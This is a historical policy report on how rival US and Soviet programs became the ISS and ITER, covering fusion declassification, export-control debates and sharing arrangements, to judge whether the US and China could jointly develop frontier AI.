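# How Rival National Programs Became the International Space Station and ITER, and What This Implies for Frontier AI

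## The two projects and the claim drawn from them

The International Space Station (ISS) is a permanently crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The United States and Russia are partners in both, and both grew out of programs that the United States and the Soviet Union ran in competition during the Cold War. Both are examples of pooling, in which rival states build or run one shared project in place of separate national ones. Exchanging data or visits alone does not count as pooling.

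One could conclude from the two projects that rivals can pool a technology only once it is no longer militarily decisive. This report calls that the fading claim. A technology is militarily decisive when a lead in it could change who would win a war or who could coerce whom. If the claim is right, the United States and China are unlikely to develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) jointly for as long as it is militarily decisive. Two cases are limited evidence for a general rule, and how far they support it depends on what the partners shared, when they agreed to share it and what each kept to itself.

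### What the station and ITER are

Five space agencies run the station: NASA for the United States, Roscosmos for Russia, and the agencies of Europe, Japan and Canada. They represent 15 countries, according to NASA's *Station Facts*. The first element was launched in 1998. An American, William Shepherd, and two Russians, Yuri Gidzenko and Sergei Krikalev, moved in on 2 November 2000, and people have lived aboard since, as Kennedy recounts in *After the ISS* (2026). The crew, usually seven people, runs experiments in near-weightlessness and studies what long stays in space do to the body, partly to prepare for flights to the Moon and Mars. Each agency controls the hardware it supplied. But neither the American nor the Russian segment can operate alone, according to NASA's *The International Space Station*, because the station relies on Russian propulsion and the Russian segment draws some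 of its power from American solar arrays.

The station is near the end of its life. Russia and the United States agreed in July 2026 to keep it running through 2030 and then wind it down, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). That date may still change. A month earlier, *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* (Turner, 2026) reported plans at NASA and in Congress to keep the station in orbit until at least 2032.

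ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They want it to produce a burning plasma, which is fuel kept hot mostly by its own fusion reactions. The design goal in ITER's *In a Few Lines* is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The European machine JET set the record for this type of reactor in 1997, with 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. ITER is an experiment and will generate no electricity. Power plants would come later if it works.

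Europe bears 45.6 percent of ITER's construction cost, and the other six members bear 9.1 percent each. Members contribute about nine-tenths of the value in kind, as finished parts or services instead of money, which makes the total hard to state. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bold Ambition* gives ITER's own estimate of about $22 billion and a US Department of Energy estimate of as much as $65 billion. In late November 2026, the assembly crew lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's ring into place, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Research operation should begin in 2034, and operation with the full fusion fuel in 2039.

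### Fusion fuel, and why a launcher resembles a missile

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The most practical reaction on Earth joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and even that requires about 150 million °C. The fuel must also be dense enough for its nuclei to collide often, and it must stay together long enough for fusion to release as much energy as it took to heat the fuel.

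At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. Its particles carry electric charge, so magnetic fields can keep them off the walls. ITER uses this approach, called magnetic confinement. The leading design for magnetic confinement is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that Soviet researchers first developed in the late 1950s. The fuel inside a tokamak is far thinner than air, so the magnets have to hold in its heat for seconds at a time.

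At the other extreme, inertial confinement uses lasers or some other driver to compress a small fuel pellet so fast that it fuses before it flies apart. The burn lasts less than a billionth of a second, but the fuel is many times denser than lead, which makes up for the short time. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel and burns it before it can disperse, using a fission explosion as the driver. Weapons designers can therefore learn a good deal from inertial experiments that they can't learn from a tokamak.

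Space stations have a similar link to weapons through the rockets that launch them. For the first several minutes, launching a station module into orbit is much like launching a warhead at another continent. In both cases, engines fire in stages and a guidance system brings the payload to a precise speed and direction. The technology in a space launcher is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, according to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an agreement among supplier states to limit missile exports. Its strictest category covers any complete rocket, including a space launcher, that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometers, as well as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems.

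"Virtually identical" is a little strong. *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (Brockmann and Raju, 2022) calls the two technologies similar but adds that some of the requirements differ significantly. A missile may have to stand ready for years and launch within minutes, and its warhead has to survive reentry through the atmosphere. Still, launchers are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Russian Proton rocket, which carried the first station module into orbit, began as a design for an intercontinental missile. The module itself, a pressurized cabin with solar panels, was of little use as a weapon.

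### One summit, one collapse

The summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985 opened the path to ITER, but not to the International Space Station. The joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985) closes with a short paragraph in favor of the "widest practicable" international cooperation on fusion. It does not mention a space station, and its only comments on space concern preventing an arms race there. Even fusion did not look like the main business of the meeting. The Los Angeles Times reported the fusion agreement under the headline *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues*, and specified that the two leaders meant magnetic fusion.

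In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union were still working on separate space stations. Reagan had asked NASA the year before to build one within a decade. That project became Freedom, which the United States planned with Europe, Japan and Canada. Soviet engineers were building Mir. The two programs merged only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russia joined as a partner and brought in Mir-2, the planned successor to Mir. Most of the dates below come from ITER's *History* and NASA's *History's Highest Stage*.

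| Year | Fusion and ITER | Space stations and the ISS |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | Soviet researchers develop the tokamak; scientists from both blocs begin to share results | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first satellite (1957) |
| 1961 | – | Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev turns down President Kennedy's idea of a joint trip to the Moon |
| 1973–1975 | US president Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agree to cooperate on fusion (1973) | An American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz dock in orbit (1975) |
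| 1978 | INTOR, a joint design study for a fusion reactor, begins | Washington drops talks on docking its Space Shuttle with a Soviet station |
| 1984 | – | Reagan calls for an American station |
| 1985 | The Geneva summit backs cooperation on fusion | – |
| 1986 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan agree to design ITER together | The first crew boards Mir |
| 1988 | Conceptual design begins | – |
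| 1991–1992 | – | The Soviet Union collapses; Washington and Moscow issue a joint statement on space cooperation (June 1992) |
| 1993 | – | The American station, by then redesigned and renamed Alpha, merges with Mir-2 (1 November) |
| 1998–2000 | – | The first element reaches orbit; the first crew moves in |
| 2001 | The members approve the final design | – |
| 2003–2005 | China and South Korea join, then India; the members choose the French site | – |
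| 2006–2007 | Seven members sign the ITER Agreement; the ITER Organization comes into being | – |
| 2010 | Construction of the buildings starts | – |
| 2020 | Assembly of the machine starts | – |
| 2026 | Seven of nine ring sections are in place | Russia and the United States agree to operate through 2030 |

The projects differed in pace as well as starting point. The station went from a joint statement to a merger in about seventeen months, while ITER took exactly twenty-one years to go from the Geneva statement to a signed agreement to build.

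### Degrees of sharing

States can share a technology to very different degrees, and much loose argument about these two projects comes from ignoring the differences. The least demanding form is an exchange of results, in which each side keeps its own program and tells the other some of what it has found. Either side can stop at any time and lose little. Fusion scientists on both sides of the Iron Curtain were exchanging results in this way by the end of the 1950s.

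Joint design requires more of the partners, who have to agree on one machine, though none of them has promised to build it. The United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan attempted this with INTOR. Teams from their national programs met in Vienna two to four times a year but, according to an anniversary account by ITER, never produced an actual design. ITER did produce one, and remained a joint design project until 2006.

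In joint construction, the partners commit money and parts to a single machine, and a partner that leaves puts the whole project at risk. A merged program is at the far end of the scale, since the partners also give up the separate versions they had planned. Apollo–Soyuz does not fit neatly on this scale. Joint working groups made the docking systems compatible, but each country flew its own spacecraft, and the two spacecraft separated after two days. It does not count as pooling, because the countries shared a mission but not a program.

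ITER counts as joint construction. Its members joined to build the next large machine that fusion research needed after the tokamaks of the 1980s, but they also continued their national fusion programs. Saying that ITER stands "in place of" national projects is therefore partly a guess about what each member would otherwise have built. The space station is the clearer case, because two planned stations became one. But the partners kept their own launchers. According to NASA's *International Cooperation*, they launched the station's parts from different countries on different rockets and first brought them together in orbit. Crews and cargo still travel on the partners' own craft, such as the Russian Soyuz and the American Dragon.

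The scale measures how much of their separate plans the partners gave up, not how closely they work together. ITER's partners may well work together more closely than the station's. One organization assembles the ITER machine, and the members share the resulting intellectual property, whereas control centers in Houston and Moscow each command their own segment of the station.

### Making the claim testable

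As worded, the fading claim is too loose to test. "Only once" makes the loss of military value a necessary condition for pooling, so no pooling happens before it. It is easy to also treat the loss as sufficient, so that pooling follows once the military value is gone. The two claims need different evidence to disprove them.

The necessary version would be false if even one pair of rivals had built or run a joint project in a technology while a lead in it could still decide a war. Failed attempts to pool a decisive technology would fit the claim but would be weak evidence for it, since joint projects fail for many reasons. The sufficient version would be false if rivals had kept their work separate on a technology that had lost its military value, despite having good reason to share the cost. Fusion is already a difficult case for this version. The two blocs probably would not have exchanged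 results on magnetic confinement in the late 1950s if they had thought it could lead to a decisive weapon, yet the agreement to build ITER came almost half a century later. Pooling did eventually follow, but if the sufficient version sets no time limit, no case can refute it.

Either way, the evidence for when a technology stopped being decisive has to be something other than the pooling. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the only evidence that the technology had stopped being decisive is that states shared it. Declassification, military budgets and export-control lists can all supply an independent date.

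The claim also applies only to rivals. Allies share decisive weapons technology fairly often, so Freedom, with its European, Japanese and Canadian partners, is not evidence for or against it. A workable test of rivalry is whether each state's armed forces were planning for war with the other when the two made their agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union clearly met this test in 1985. The United States and Russia are harder to judge in 1993, because both nuclear arsenals were still in place but the Russian economy was in ruins and its government was seeking Western partners. If the rivalry had ended by then, the station is evidence of what former rivals can do, and the hostility may have faded rather than the technology's importance.

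*Bold Ambition* gives some support to that reading, since it lists strengthening international relations among the motives for both projects. Two kinds of cases would help tell the two explanations apart. If states on good terms still refused to share a decisive technology, that would suggest that military value matters in its own right. Finding bitter rivals that pooled a harmless technology would show that states can pool their work before relations improve.

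The claim is still ambiguous about what has to fade. On a narrow reading, it is only the pooled object, the station or the tokamak. On a broad reading, it is also closely related technology, the launcher or the physics of inertial confinement. Khrushchev's reasoning in 1961 fits the broad reading. According to NASA, he thought a joint Moon flight was impractical because any boosters used for it would have military uses.

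Although boosters still had military uses in 1993, the United States and Russia merged their stations that year, alongside a bargain over missile exports. The station refutes the broad version of the claim if Russia was still a rival, and has no bearing on it otherwise. The military value of Russian know-how may even have been a reason to bring Russia into a joint program. Brian Dailey of the National Space Council, which advised the first President Bush, feared "a hemorrhaging of technology" from Russia to less peaceful countries unless the United States stepped in.

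The narrow version of the claim is consistent with both projects, because neither a station module nor a tokamak was a decisive weapon when the partners agreed to build together. Refuting it would require a case in which rivals shared the dangerous technology itself, for example by developing a long-range rocket together while each still relied on such rockets to threaten the other.

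## How fusion research lost its military purpose

Research on controlled fusion began partly as a possible way to make material for bombs. When deuterium and tritium fuse, they release energy and a neutron, and ordinary uranium that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium. A fusion reactor could therefore have supplied a weapons program even if it never generated useful electricity. It could also have made tritium, which is used in hydrogen bombs, if lithium replaced the uranium.

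### The plutonium arithmetic

Fission reactors were already making plutonium by 1950, so the military case for fusion depended on cost. Chuyanov (2009) explained the reasoning in *History of Fusion*, a set of slides for a seminar at ITER. An atom that splits in a fission reactor releases about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) and two or three neutrons. One neutron has to split the next atom and some are lost, which leaves about one to breed plutonium. The reactor therefore produces about 200 MeV of heat for each plutonium atom it makes.

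A fusion reaction releases only 17.5 MeV of energy and one fast neutron. The reactor needs two neutrons per reaction, one to replace the tritium it burns and one to breed plutonium. The fast neutron can provide the second by knocking it out of a suitable nucleus, so the reactor can make one plutonium atom for about every 17.5 MeV of heat.

Dividing 200 by 17.5 gives a little over 11. A fission reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would need about nine days to breed a kilogram of plutonium. At that ratio, a fusion reactor of the same power would need about 20 hours. Chuyanov rounds the ratio to ten and, assuming that a plant's cost is proportional to its power, concludes that fusion breeding would be about ten times cheaper.

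The physics holds up fairly well. In 1951 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated that an 880-megawatt fusion reactor burning deuterium alone could make 100 grams of tritium a day, or about 8 kilograms of uranium-233, another bomb material. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) reproduces his figures, which work out at about 23 MeV of heat per uranium atom made, roughly a ninth of the fission figure. *Starpower* (1987), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, gives fusion a smaller advantage. By its estimate, a fusion reactor would produce about one-sixth as much heat as a fission reactor with the same neutron output. That comparison covers all the neutrons, whereas Chuyanov counts only those left over for breeding.

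The assumption about cost is much weaker. Unlike a fission reactor, a fusion reactor needs powerful magnets and a way to heat its fuel to extreme temperatures. If fusion heat cost ten times as much per megawatt as fission heat, the advantage would disappear. Nobody in 1950 could have known the real cost, since no fusion reactor existed.

The governments had several materials in mind, though Chuyanov mentions only plutonium. Shafranov and his colleagues name tritium and uranium-233, and call the prospect of making bomb material the "decisive factor" in the Soviet decision to fund the work. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American officials were interested in tritium and plutonium, but they also hoped to generate electricity and wanted to keep the country's scientific lead.

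Both governments started formal programs in 1951 and kept them secret. The American program, code-named Project Sherwood, grew from 8 staff in 1952 to more than 200 in 1956. In Moscow, even top secret reports used code words for a time. Plasma was "goo", temperature was "altitude" and a magnetic field was a "jet".

### Why Kurchatov could speak at Harwell

In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear program, traveled to Britain with Khrushchev and lectured on fusion to about 300 physicists at Harwell, the center of British nuclear research. American and British fusion work was still secret, as TIME's *Science* reported at the time. Kurchatov described experiments with pinches, in which a strong electric current through a gas creates a magnetic field that squeezes the gas. His team had detected neutrons and at first taken them for a sign of fusion, but then traced them to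 another process, according to The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper.

Chuyanov gives four reasons why Kurchatov could persuade Khrushchev to open the research. By 1956 the Soviet Union had solved its plutonium problem by other means, so the armed forces had no interest in fusion. Fusion had also proved much harder than expected and needed a combined world effort. Finally, it might become humanity's biggest source of energy, and it was an ideal subject for international cooperation.

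The first two are well supported. The "other means" were fission reactors, and the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy* mentions Soviet reactors at Tomsk that made both plutonium and electricity in the 1950s. Britain did the same at its Calder Hall power station, which opened in 1956 mainly to make plutonium for weapons, according to The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 3*. Meanwhile, Soviet fusion experiments had stalled at temperatures of 10 to 30 electronvolts, far below the 10,000 or more a reactor would need. Shafranov and colleagues place Kurchatov's decision to declassify in this period of "profound pessimism". In 1955, a few months before Harwell, he opened the work to a wider audience at a conference that was still secret.

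The American debate was similar. Some scientists wanted to delay declassification because they expected to control fusion soon. Others argued that using fusion to make weapons material was still hypothetical, while the US government had already declassified the fission technology that actually made it.

Prestige and propaganda probably mattered too. ITER's *60 years ago* connects the lecture to Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence", announced two months earlier, and to the confidence that the hydrogen bomb had given Soviet leaders. It also quotes the historian Robin Herman, who wrote that the Soviet Union had "overturned the rules of the Cold War information game". Many American officials suspected that the lecture was a trick to get naive physicists to give away secrets. In the House of Commons, one member praised it as an example of "co-operative co-existence" and asked whether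 Britain could release equivalent information, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1956).

The propaganda motive is compatible with Chuyanov's explanation. It helps to explain why Kurchatov spoke abroad, during a state visit, but a government that wants credit for openness will still prefer to reveal something it can give up with little harm. It is hard to tell which motive mattered most. Chuyanov calls his history a personal view and presented it more than fifty years after the speech.

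He also makes the British response sound quicker than it was. According to his slides, the British government decided to open up its own research after the lecture. But three weeks after Kurchatov spoke, the minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that the lecture did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification (Hansard, 1956).

### From Geneva to the Moscow tokamak

Fusion research became generally open in September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States declassified its magnetic fusion research there, and Soviet scientists published theirs in four volumes. The American, British and Soviet programs turned out to be about equally advanced and to be following similar approaches. Edward Teller, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California and had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told the conference it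 was wonderful that they could "all talk and work together freely".

By 1958, governments on both sides of the Cold War had decided that magnetic fusion research was safe to publish, 28 years before they agreed to design ITER together. That decision is evidence, independent of the later pooling, that the military purpose had faded. According to Shafranov and his colleagues, the Soviet program had turned to peaceful uses even earlier, but it stayed secret for a while after the military reason for secrecy had gone.

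Sharing fusion research openly nearly led the Soviets to abandon the tokamak. The main attraction at Geneva was the stellarator, an American design that confines plasma with twisted external magnetic fields and needs no current in the plasma. It impressed Kurchatov so much that he urged one of his researchers to build one instead of T-3, the next Soviet tokamak. Shafranov and a colleague compared the two designs and argued for the tokamak, partly because its chamber was wider and the walls would disturb the plasma less, and T-3 went ahead.

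Ten years later, at a conference in Novosibirsk, the Soviet team reported that electrons in T-3 had reached more than 10 million °C and that the plasma had stayed hot for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. The plasma in Princeton's stellarator had never been hotter than 1 million °C or lasted longer than one thousandth of a second. Many American scientists did not believe the Soviet figures, so Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion program, invited a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature with its own equipment.

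In the spring of 1969, five men from the Culham laboratory set up 5 tonnes of equipment at the Kurchatov Institute, and Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange. The team fired a laser through the plasma and recorded the light scattered by its electrons. Hotter electrons move faster and spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the spread gives the temperature directly. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* recounts that by early August the team had measured 88 plasma shots, most of them around 10 million °C. Their paper in *Nature*, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), gives temperatures of 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 to 12 million °C.

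Princeton converted its stellarator into a tokamak and matched the T-3 results within months. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also took up the design. The visit was only an exchange of results, but it required unusual trust for the time because the Kurchatov Institute had grown out of the Soviet bomb program. The visit also gave ITER's later partners a common type of machine.

### The approach that stayed in the weapons laboratories

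Inertial confinement is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison with the tokamak. It uses the same fuel and reaction, and the same countries worked on it in the same decades. The main difference is that it resembles a bomb. A classification bulletin from the US Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and their Applications* (1970) based secrecy on this difference. Confining a plasma solely with electromagnetic fields was unclassified, but using lasers to implode material to high compression could be secret.

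American officials restricted weapons-related fusion research even at private companies. In October 1969, two months after the British team finished its laser measurements on the Soviet tokamak in Moscow, the physicist Keith Brueckner told the US government about his idea for laser fusion. Officials ordered him and his business partner to stop work immediately, mainly because the idea was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb, according to Scienceline.

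By 1987 little had changed. Appendix B of *Starpower* describes a program that was funded from the nuclear weapons budget, operated largely in weapons laboratories and kept a substantial part of its results secret. Researchers used the experiments to check computer models of weapons and to study how materials behave inside them. A more powerful facility could also reproduce the radiation from a nuclear explosion, which would be especially useful if a treaty banned underground tests. National security rules restricted international collaboration much more than they did in magnetic fusion.

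Officials did not treat all inertial fusion research alike, and its secrecy depended on how much a weapons designer could learn from it. The University of Rochester did only unclassified work, on a laser method less relevant to weapons than the one at Livermore. The civilian office that paid for magnetic fusion also paid for research on heavy-ion accelerators, another way to drive the pellet.

Some results crossed the Iron Curtain. According to Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron‐beam fusion* (1977), a group at the Kurchatov Institute reported in 1976 that it had produced fusion neutrons by striking pellets with electron beams. A year later the American weapons laboratory Sandia reported about as many neutrons, though each group used its own machine.

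The US Department of Energy decided in December 1993 to declassify parts of its inertial fusion program. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that researchers abroad were publishing work that often duplicated secret American results. Keeping those results secret no longer gave the United States much of a lead. Even so, rivals do not appear to have built or run a large inertial fusion facility together since.

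The most powerful fusion laser today, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, is still a weapons facility. In 2022 it became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion experiment than its lasers delivered to the target. It set its record on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The fusion energy released was about the same as from 2 kilograms of TNT. A power plant would need explosions nearly fifty times larger, several times a second.

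Weapons researchers can already use the much smaller yield. On 1 October 2025, they exposed plutonium from an old warhead and from a newly made one to neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot to see how the material would survive a nuclear attack. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) describes a stockpile experiment with fusion yield as the first of its kind. Operators have since had to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules for now because of wear on the optics, but a planned upgrade to 2.6 megajoules could raise yields above 30 megajoules.

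The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, moved that upgrade forward in April 2026. Its head, Brandon Williams, said the country holds "a decisive scientific advantage over our adversaries" (NNSA, 2026). The agency is also widening access to the field, but to an American company. In August it signed a cooperation agreement with Pacific Fusion, a private firm that is building its own high-yield facility in New Mexico (NNSA, 2026).

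The comparison between tokamaks and inertial fusion supports the claim about fading military value, but the two also differed in funding. Tokamaks work better as they get bigger, and Chuyanov argues that nobody can build a small, cheap model of a fusion reactor, which gave governments a strong reason to share the cost. Inertial fusion had less need of foreign partners because it had money from a weapons budget. Cost could therefore explain why countries didn't pool their inertial fusion research, but it doesn't explain the secrecy, or why the rules were looser for the methods least like a bomb.

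### What military use remains

Magnetic fusion kept some military value. Its most plausible remaining military use is making tritium for nuclear weapons. Tritium decays at 5.5 percent a year, so the United States has to keep replacing it even if it builds no new weapons. In 1987 the country relied for tritium on four fission reactors in South Carolina that were about 35 years old, so the question of how to replace them was urgent.

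Appendix A of *Starpower*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, discusses using fusion reactors to make tritium for nuclear weapons. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, had found that fusion reactors had promising features for this purpose but would not be ready in time. It recommended that the Department of Energy keep reviewing the idea. Military money would have raised fusion's priority, but *Starpower* warned that a link to weapons could make fusion power less acceptable to the public. A reactor that generates electricity would have little tritium to spare for weapons, because it needs so much for its own fuel.

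Fusion neutrons could also still be used to breed fissionable material, which was the original purpose. *Thermonuclear Power Engineering* (Strelkov, 2017), a review from the Kurchatov Institute, still lists this as a possible use, though for reactor fuel. The same process can make plutonium for bombs. ITER has a working group on export control, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Michael Roberts, a former US fusion official, was chairing it when Degitz interviewed him for *Michael Roberts* (2015).

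These uses give a state little advantage over a rival that already has fission reactors, which can make both tritium and plutonium. By the time of the Geneva summit, a tokamak could in principle help a weapons program, but a lead in tokamaks could not plausibly decide a war. The Pentagon still objected to parts of the joint project.

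## From the Geneva summit to the ITER agreement

The project that divided the Reagan administration began in 1978, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna launched INTOR, the four-party reactor study, at the Soviet Union's suggestion. The study considered what would come after the large tokamaks that its members were then planning or building. Between meetings, their teams worked on the same tasks in their home countries, part-time and without a deadline. Governments had few objections to this arrangement. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, INTOR raised no national security concerns, and most analysts thought it had identified the critical physics and engineering problems.

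### What survived the invasion of Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more damage to direct US-Soviet fusion exchanges than to INTOR. Under the agreement Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1973, about six exchanges normally went in each direction every year, but none took place in 1980 or 1981. When they resumed, the US government limited them to plasma theory, experimental physics and the technology needed for experiments, excluding power reactor engineering.

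The 1973 agreement was due to expire in June 1983. The papers on its renewal, in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, contain most of the arguments that officials would later have about ITER. The Energy Department wanted to renew it because it believed the United States needed the exchange visits more than the Soviet Union did. Soviet scientists could read almost all American fusion research in open journals, while Soviet papers came out late and left out important details. Nearly all the department's detailed knowledge of the Soviet program came from the exchanges, which also let it observe Soviet technologies with possible military uses.

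The White House science office doubted that the visits had much scientific value and saw them as a significant channel for technology transfer to the Soviet Union. The intelligence agencies would accept renewing the agreement if the exchanges covered only theory and data analysis, which would keep Soviet visitors away from American equipment. One member of the National Security Council staff also worried that renewal would look like a return to détente. The State Department favored renewal, partly because Washington could then tighten or relax the exchanges as relations changed. The Defense Department made no recommendation. The council's staff advised Reagan to renew the agreement, with safeguards.

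Meanwhile, the Western countries had started planning without the Soviet Union. At the Versailles economic summit of 1982, they chose fusion as one of 18 possible areas for joint work on technology, and a working group began discussing which large machines they would need. Evgeny Velikhov, who had run the Soviet fusion program since 1973, believed that those talks had stalled by 1985.

### How the offer reached Reagan

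Velikhov had known Mikhail Gorbachev since their student days. Soon after Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Velikhov suggested that he propose a joint fusion project to President François Mitterrand on his coming visit to Paris. As Velikhov told Petrov in *Evgeny Velikhov* (2015), he first tried the idea on Michael Roberts, the American fusion official, in a restaurant in Vienna. Roberts was sure nothing would come of it. Mitterrand took up the idea at once when Gorbachev visited in October.

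Both men had practical reasons for the proposal. According to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*, Gorbachev wanted to reduce the tension and the cost of the Cold War, and fusion was a field in which Soviet scientists could work with anyone as equals. Velikhov had understood since INTOR that foreign interest could help his program. The program needed help because Soviet plasma physicists were competing for money with researchers in other energy fields, such as breeder reactors.

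Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed building a prototype fusion reactor over breakfast with the Americans in New York on 25 October 1985. The State Department's *The Secretary's Meeting with Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze* (1985) shows that the proposal was a small part of the meeting, raised after missiles, nuclear tests, chemical weapons and air travel. He listed the partners as the socialist countries, China, the United States, Western Europe and Japan, and said the project would not conflict with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles. Nobody at the meeting had suggested that it would, so he may have expected Washington to connect fusion with missile defense.

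Secretary of State George Shultz replied that he had not expected the proposal. His former company had worked on fusion, and he had thought the technology was far from development, but he agreed to look at the idea.

The Energy Department brought in the CIA ten days later. Casey and Nall's *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (1985) is an exchange of notes between the agency's director and his science officer. In it, Nall reports that Alvin Trivelpiece, the department's head of energy research, had called to let Casey know that the energy secretary was about to telephone him about the Soviet offer. Trivelpiece was one of the project's main supporters, so he was probably not trying to stop it.

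The Geneva statement that November ended with a paragraph on fusion that specified no machine, budget or date. But William Martin, of Reagan's National Security Council staff, later called fusion cooperation the summit's only tangible product. Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together for a time, according to a secondhand account Roberts gave Degitz.

### The fight in Washington

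The supporters had to win over their own government before Reagan could agree to anything. Charles Newstead, a fusion physicist at the State Department, remembered several "shouting matches" over the Soviet offer in the White House Situation Room. He ended one argument by pointing out that he was the only one with a PhD in physics. Some officials feared that the project would give the Russians the secret of "Star Wars", the nickname of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles.

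Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his assistant secretary Richard Perle were "totally against" the plan, according to Velikhov. One of them, apparently Perle, asked Velikhov why the United States needed Soviet fusion. In a 1986 article quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, Perle wrote that Soviet agents had "successfully exploited the openness of the U.S. and European scientific communities" to collect militarily useful information.

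The physics of tokamaks had been public for 27 years, so there was little left to protect in it. Opponents were worried about the equipment around the plasma. The Office of Technology Assessment names three examples of fusion technology that could have military uses after some modification:

- **Neutral beams** heat the plasma with fast atoms. The atoms carry no electric charge, so they can cross the tokamak's magnetic field. For the same reason the Earth's magnetic field would not bend them, and the Strategic Defense Initiative was studying similar beams for use against missiles in space.
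- **High-power microwaves** also heat the plasma. Powerful microwave sources are useful in radar and might damage an enemy's electronics.
- **Plasma diagnostics** are the instruments that measure conditions inside the plasma. Some of the same fast detectors and lasers can help weapons researchers with their own experiments.

A fusion device could need very large changes to become a weapon. A typical neutral beam for a tokamak in the 1980s gave its particles energies of about 100,000 electronvolts, while a beam weapon would have needed roughly a thousand times as much. Supporters of the project argued that adapting fusion equipment for military use might take as much skill as inventing it. They pointed out that the United States already had the technologies from fusion research and was still spending billions of dollars to turn them into missile defenses. But this example also supports the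 concern about military use, since it shows that American weapons researchers had found fusion technology worth starting from.

Opponents had a better argument, which was that Soviet engineers in a shared laboratory would spend years beside Western colleagues and learn how they designed, tested and repaired advanced equipment. Governments could block the export of a microwave tube by refusing a license, but it would be much harder to keep engineers from taking home what they had learned about repairing one. Opponents thought the Soviet side would gain far more from this than the West.

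The Pentagon's concern about losing technology to the Soviet Union assumed that the West was ahead, which was not always true. One of the technologies that worried it was the gyrotron, a powerful source of microwaves. John Sheffield of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told *Science* in 1986 that the Americans had learned from the Russians that a gyrotron was possible.

Supporters proposed to deal with sensitive parts one at a time. The partners could restrict how a part was used, redesign the machine to do without it, or ask the Soviet Union to supply it. A Soviet-built gyrotron, for example, would reveal no American manufacturing secrets. But any of these remedies could make the reactor worse. If the partners used old technology to avoid revealing their best, the machine might no longer be worth the trouble of building together.

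### The COCOM promise

On the last day of the Geneva summit, the White House tried to answer the critics with a one-page fact sheet, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985). It argued that scientists in many countries understood the basics of fusion devices, and that the Soviet Union had built advanced ones itself. It also promised that "U.S. and allied participation" would strictly follow the rules of COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc.

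This wording presupposed that American allies would be involved. According to the fact sheet, Washington and Moscow were also consulting other countries that could contribute money and expertise. By the end of 1986, Washington had proposed a project in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan would be equal partners. The allies would share the cost, and most of them had already agreed to the same export limits as members of COCOM. Their participation also mattered to Moscow, because neither Europe nor Japan had tried on its own to build a machine with the Soviet Union.

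Trivelpiece assured Congress in February 1986 that the partners could build the reactor and do the necessary computing without breaking COCOM rules. Reagan's acting science adviser, John McTague, was more cautious. In May, a month after American and Soviet delegations met to discuss fusion, he warned Congress against a hasty "Geneva bandwagon". According to his testimony, in the Reagan Library's *ICCUSA (Fusion, Bilateral Exchange)*, Soviet officials had made separate deals with individual American agencies in the 1970s and had acquired important knowledge of robotics, manufacturing and information processing. He wanted one policy for the whole government before any agency expanded its work with Moscow. Three days after testifying, he sent the national security adviser a memo on the fusion initiative. The memo was still secret when archivists processed the file in 2019.

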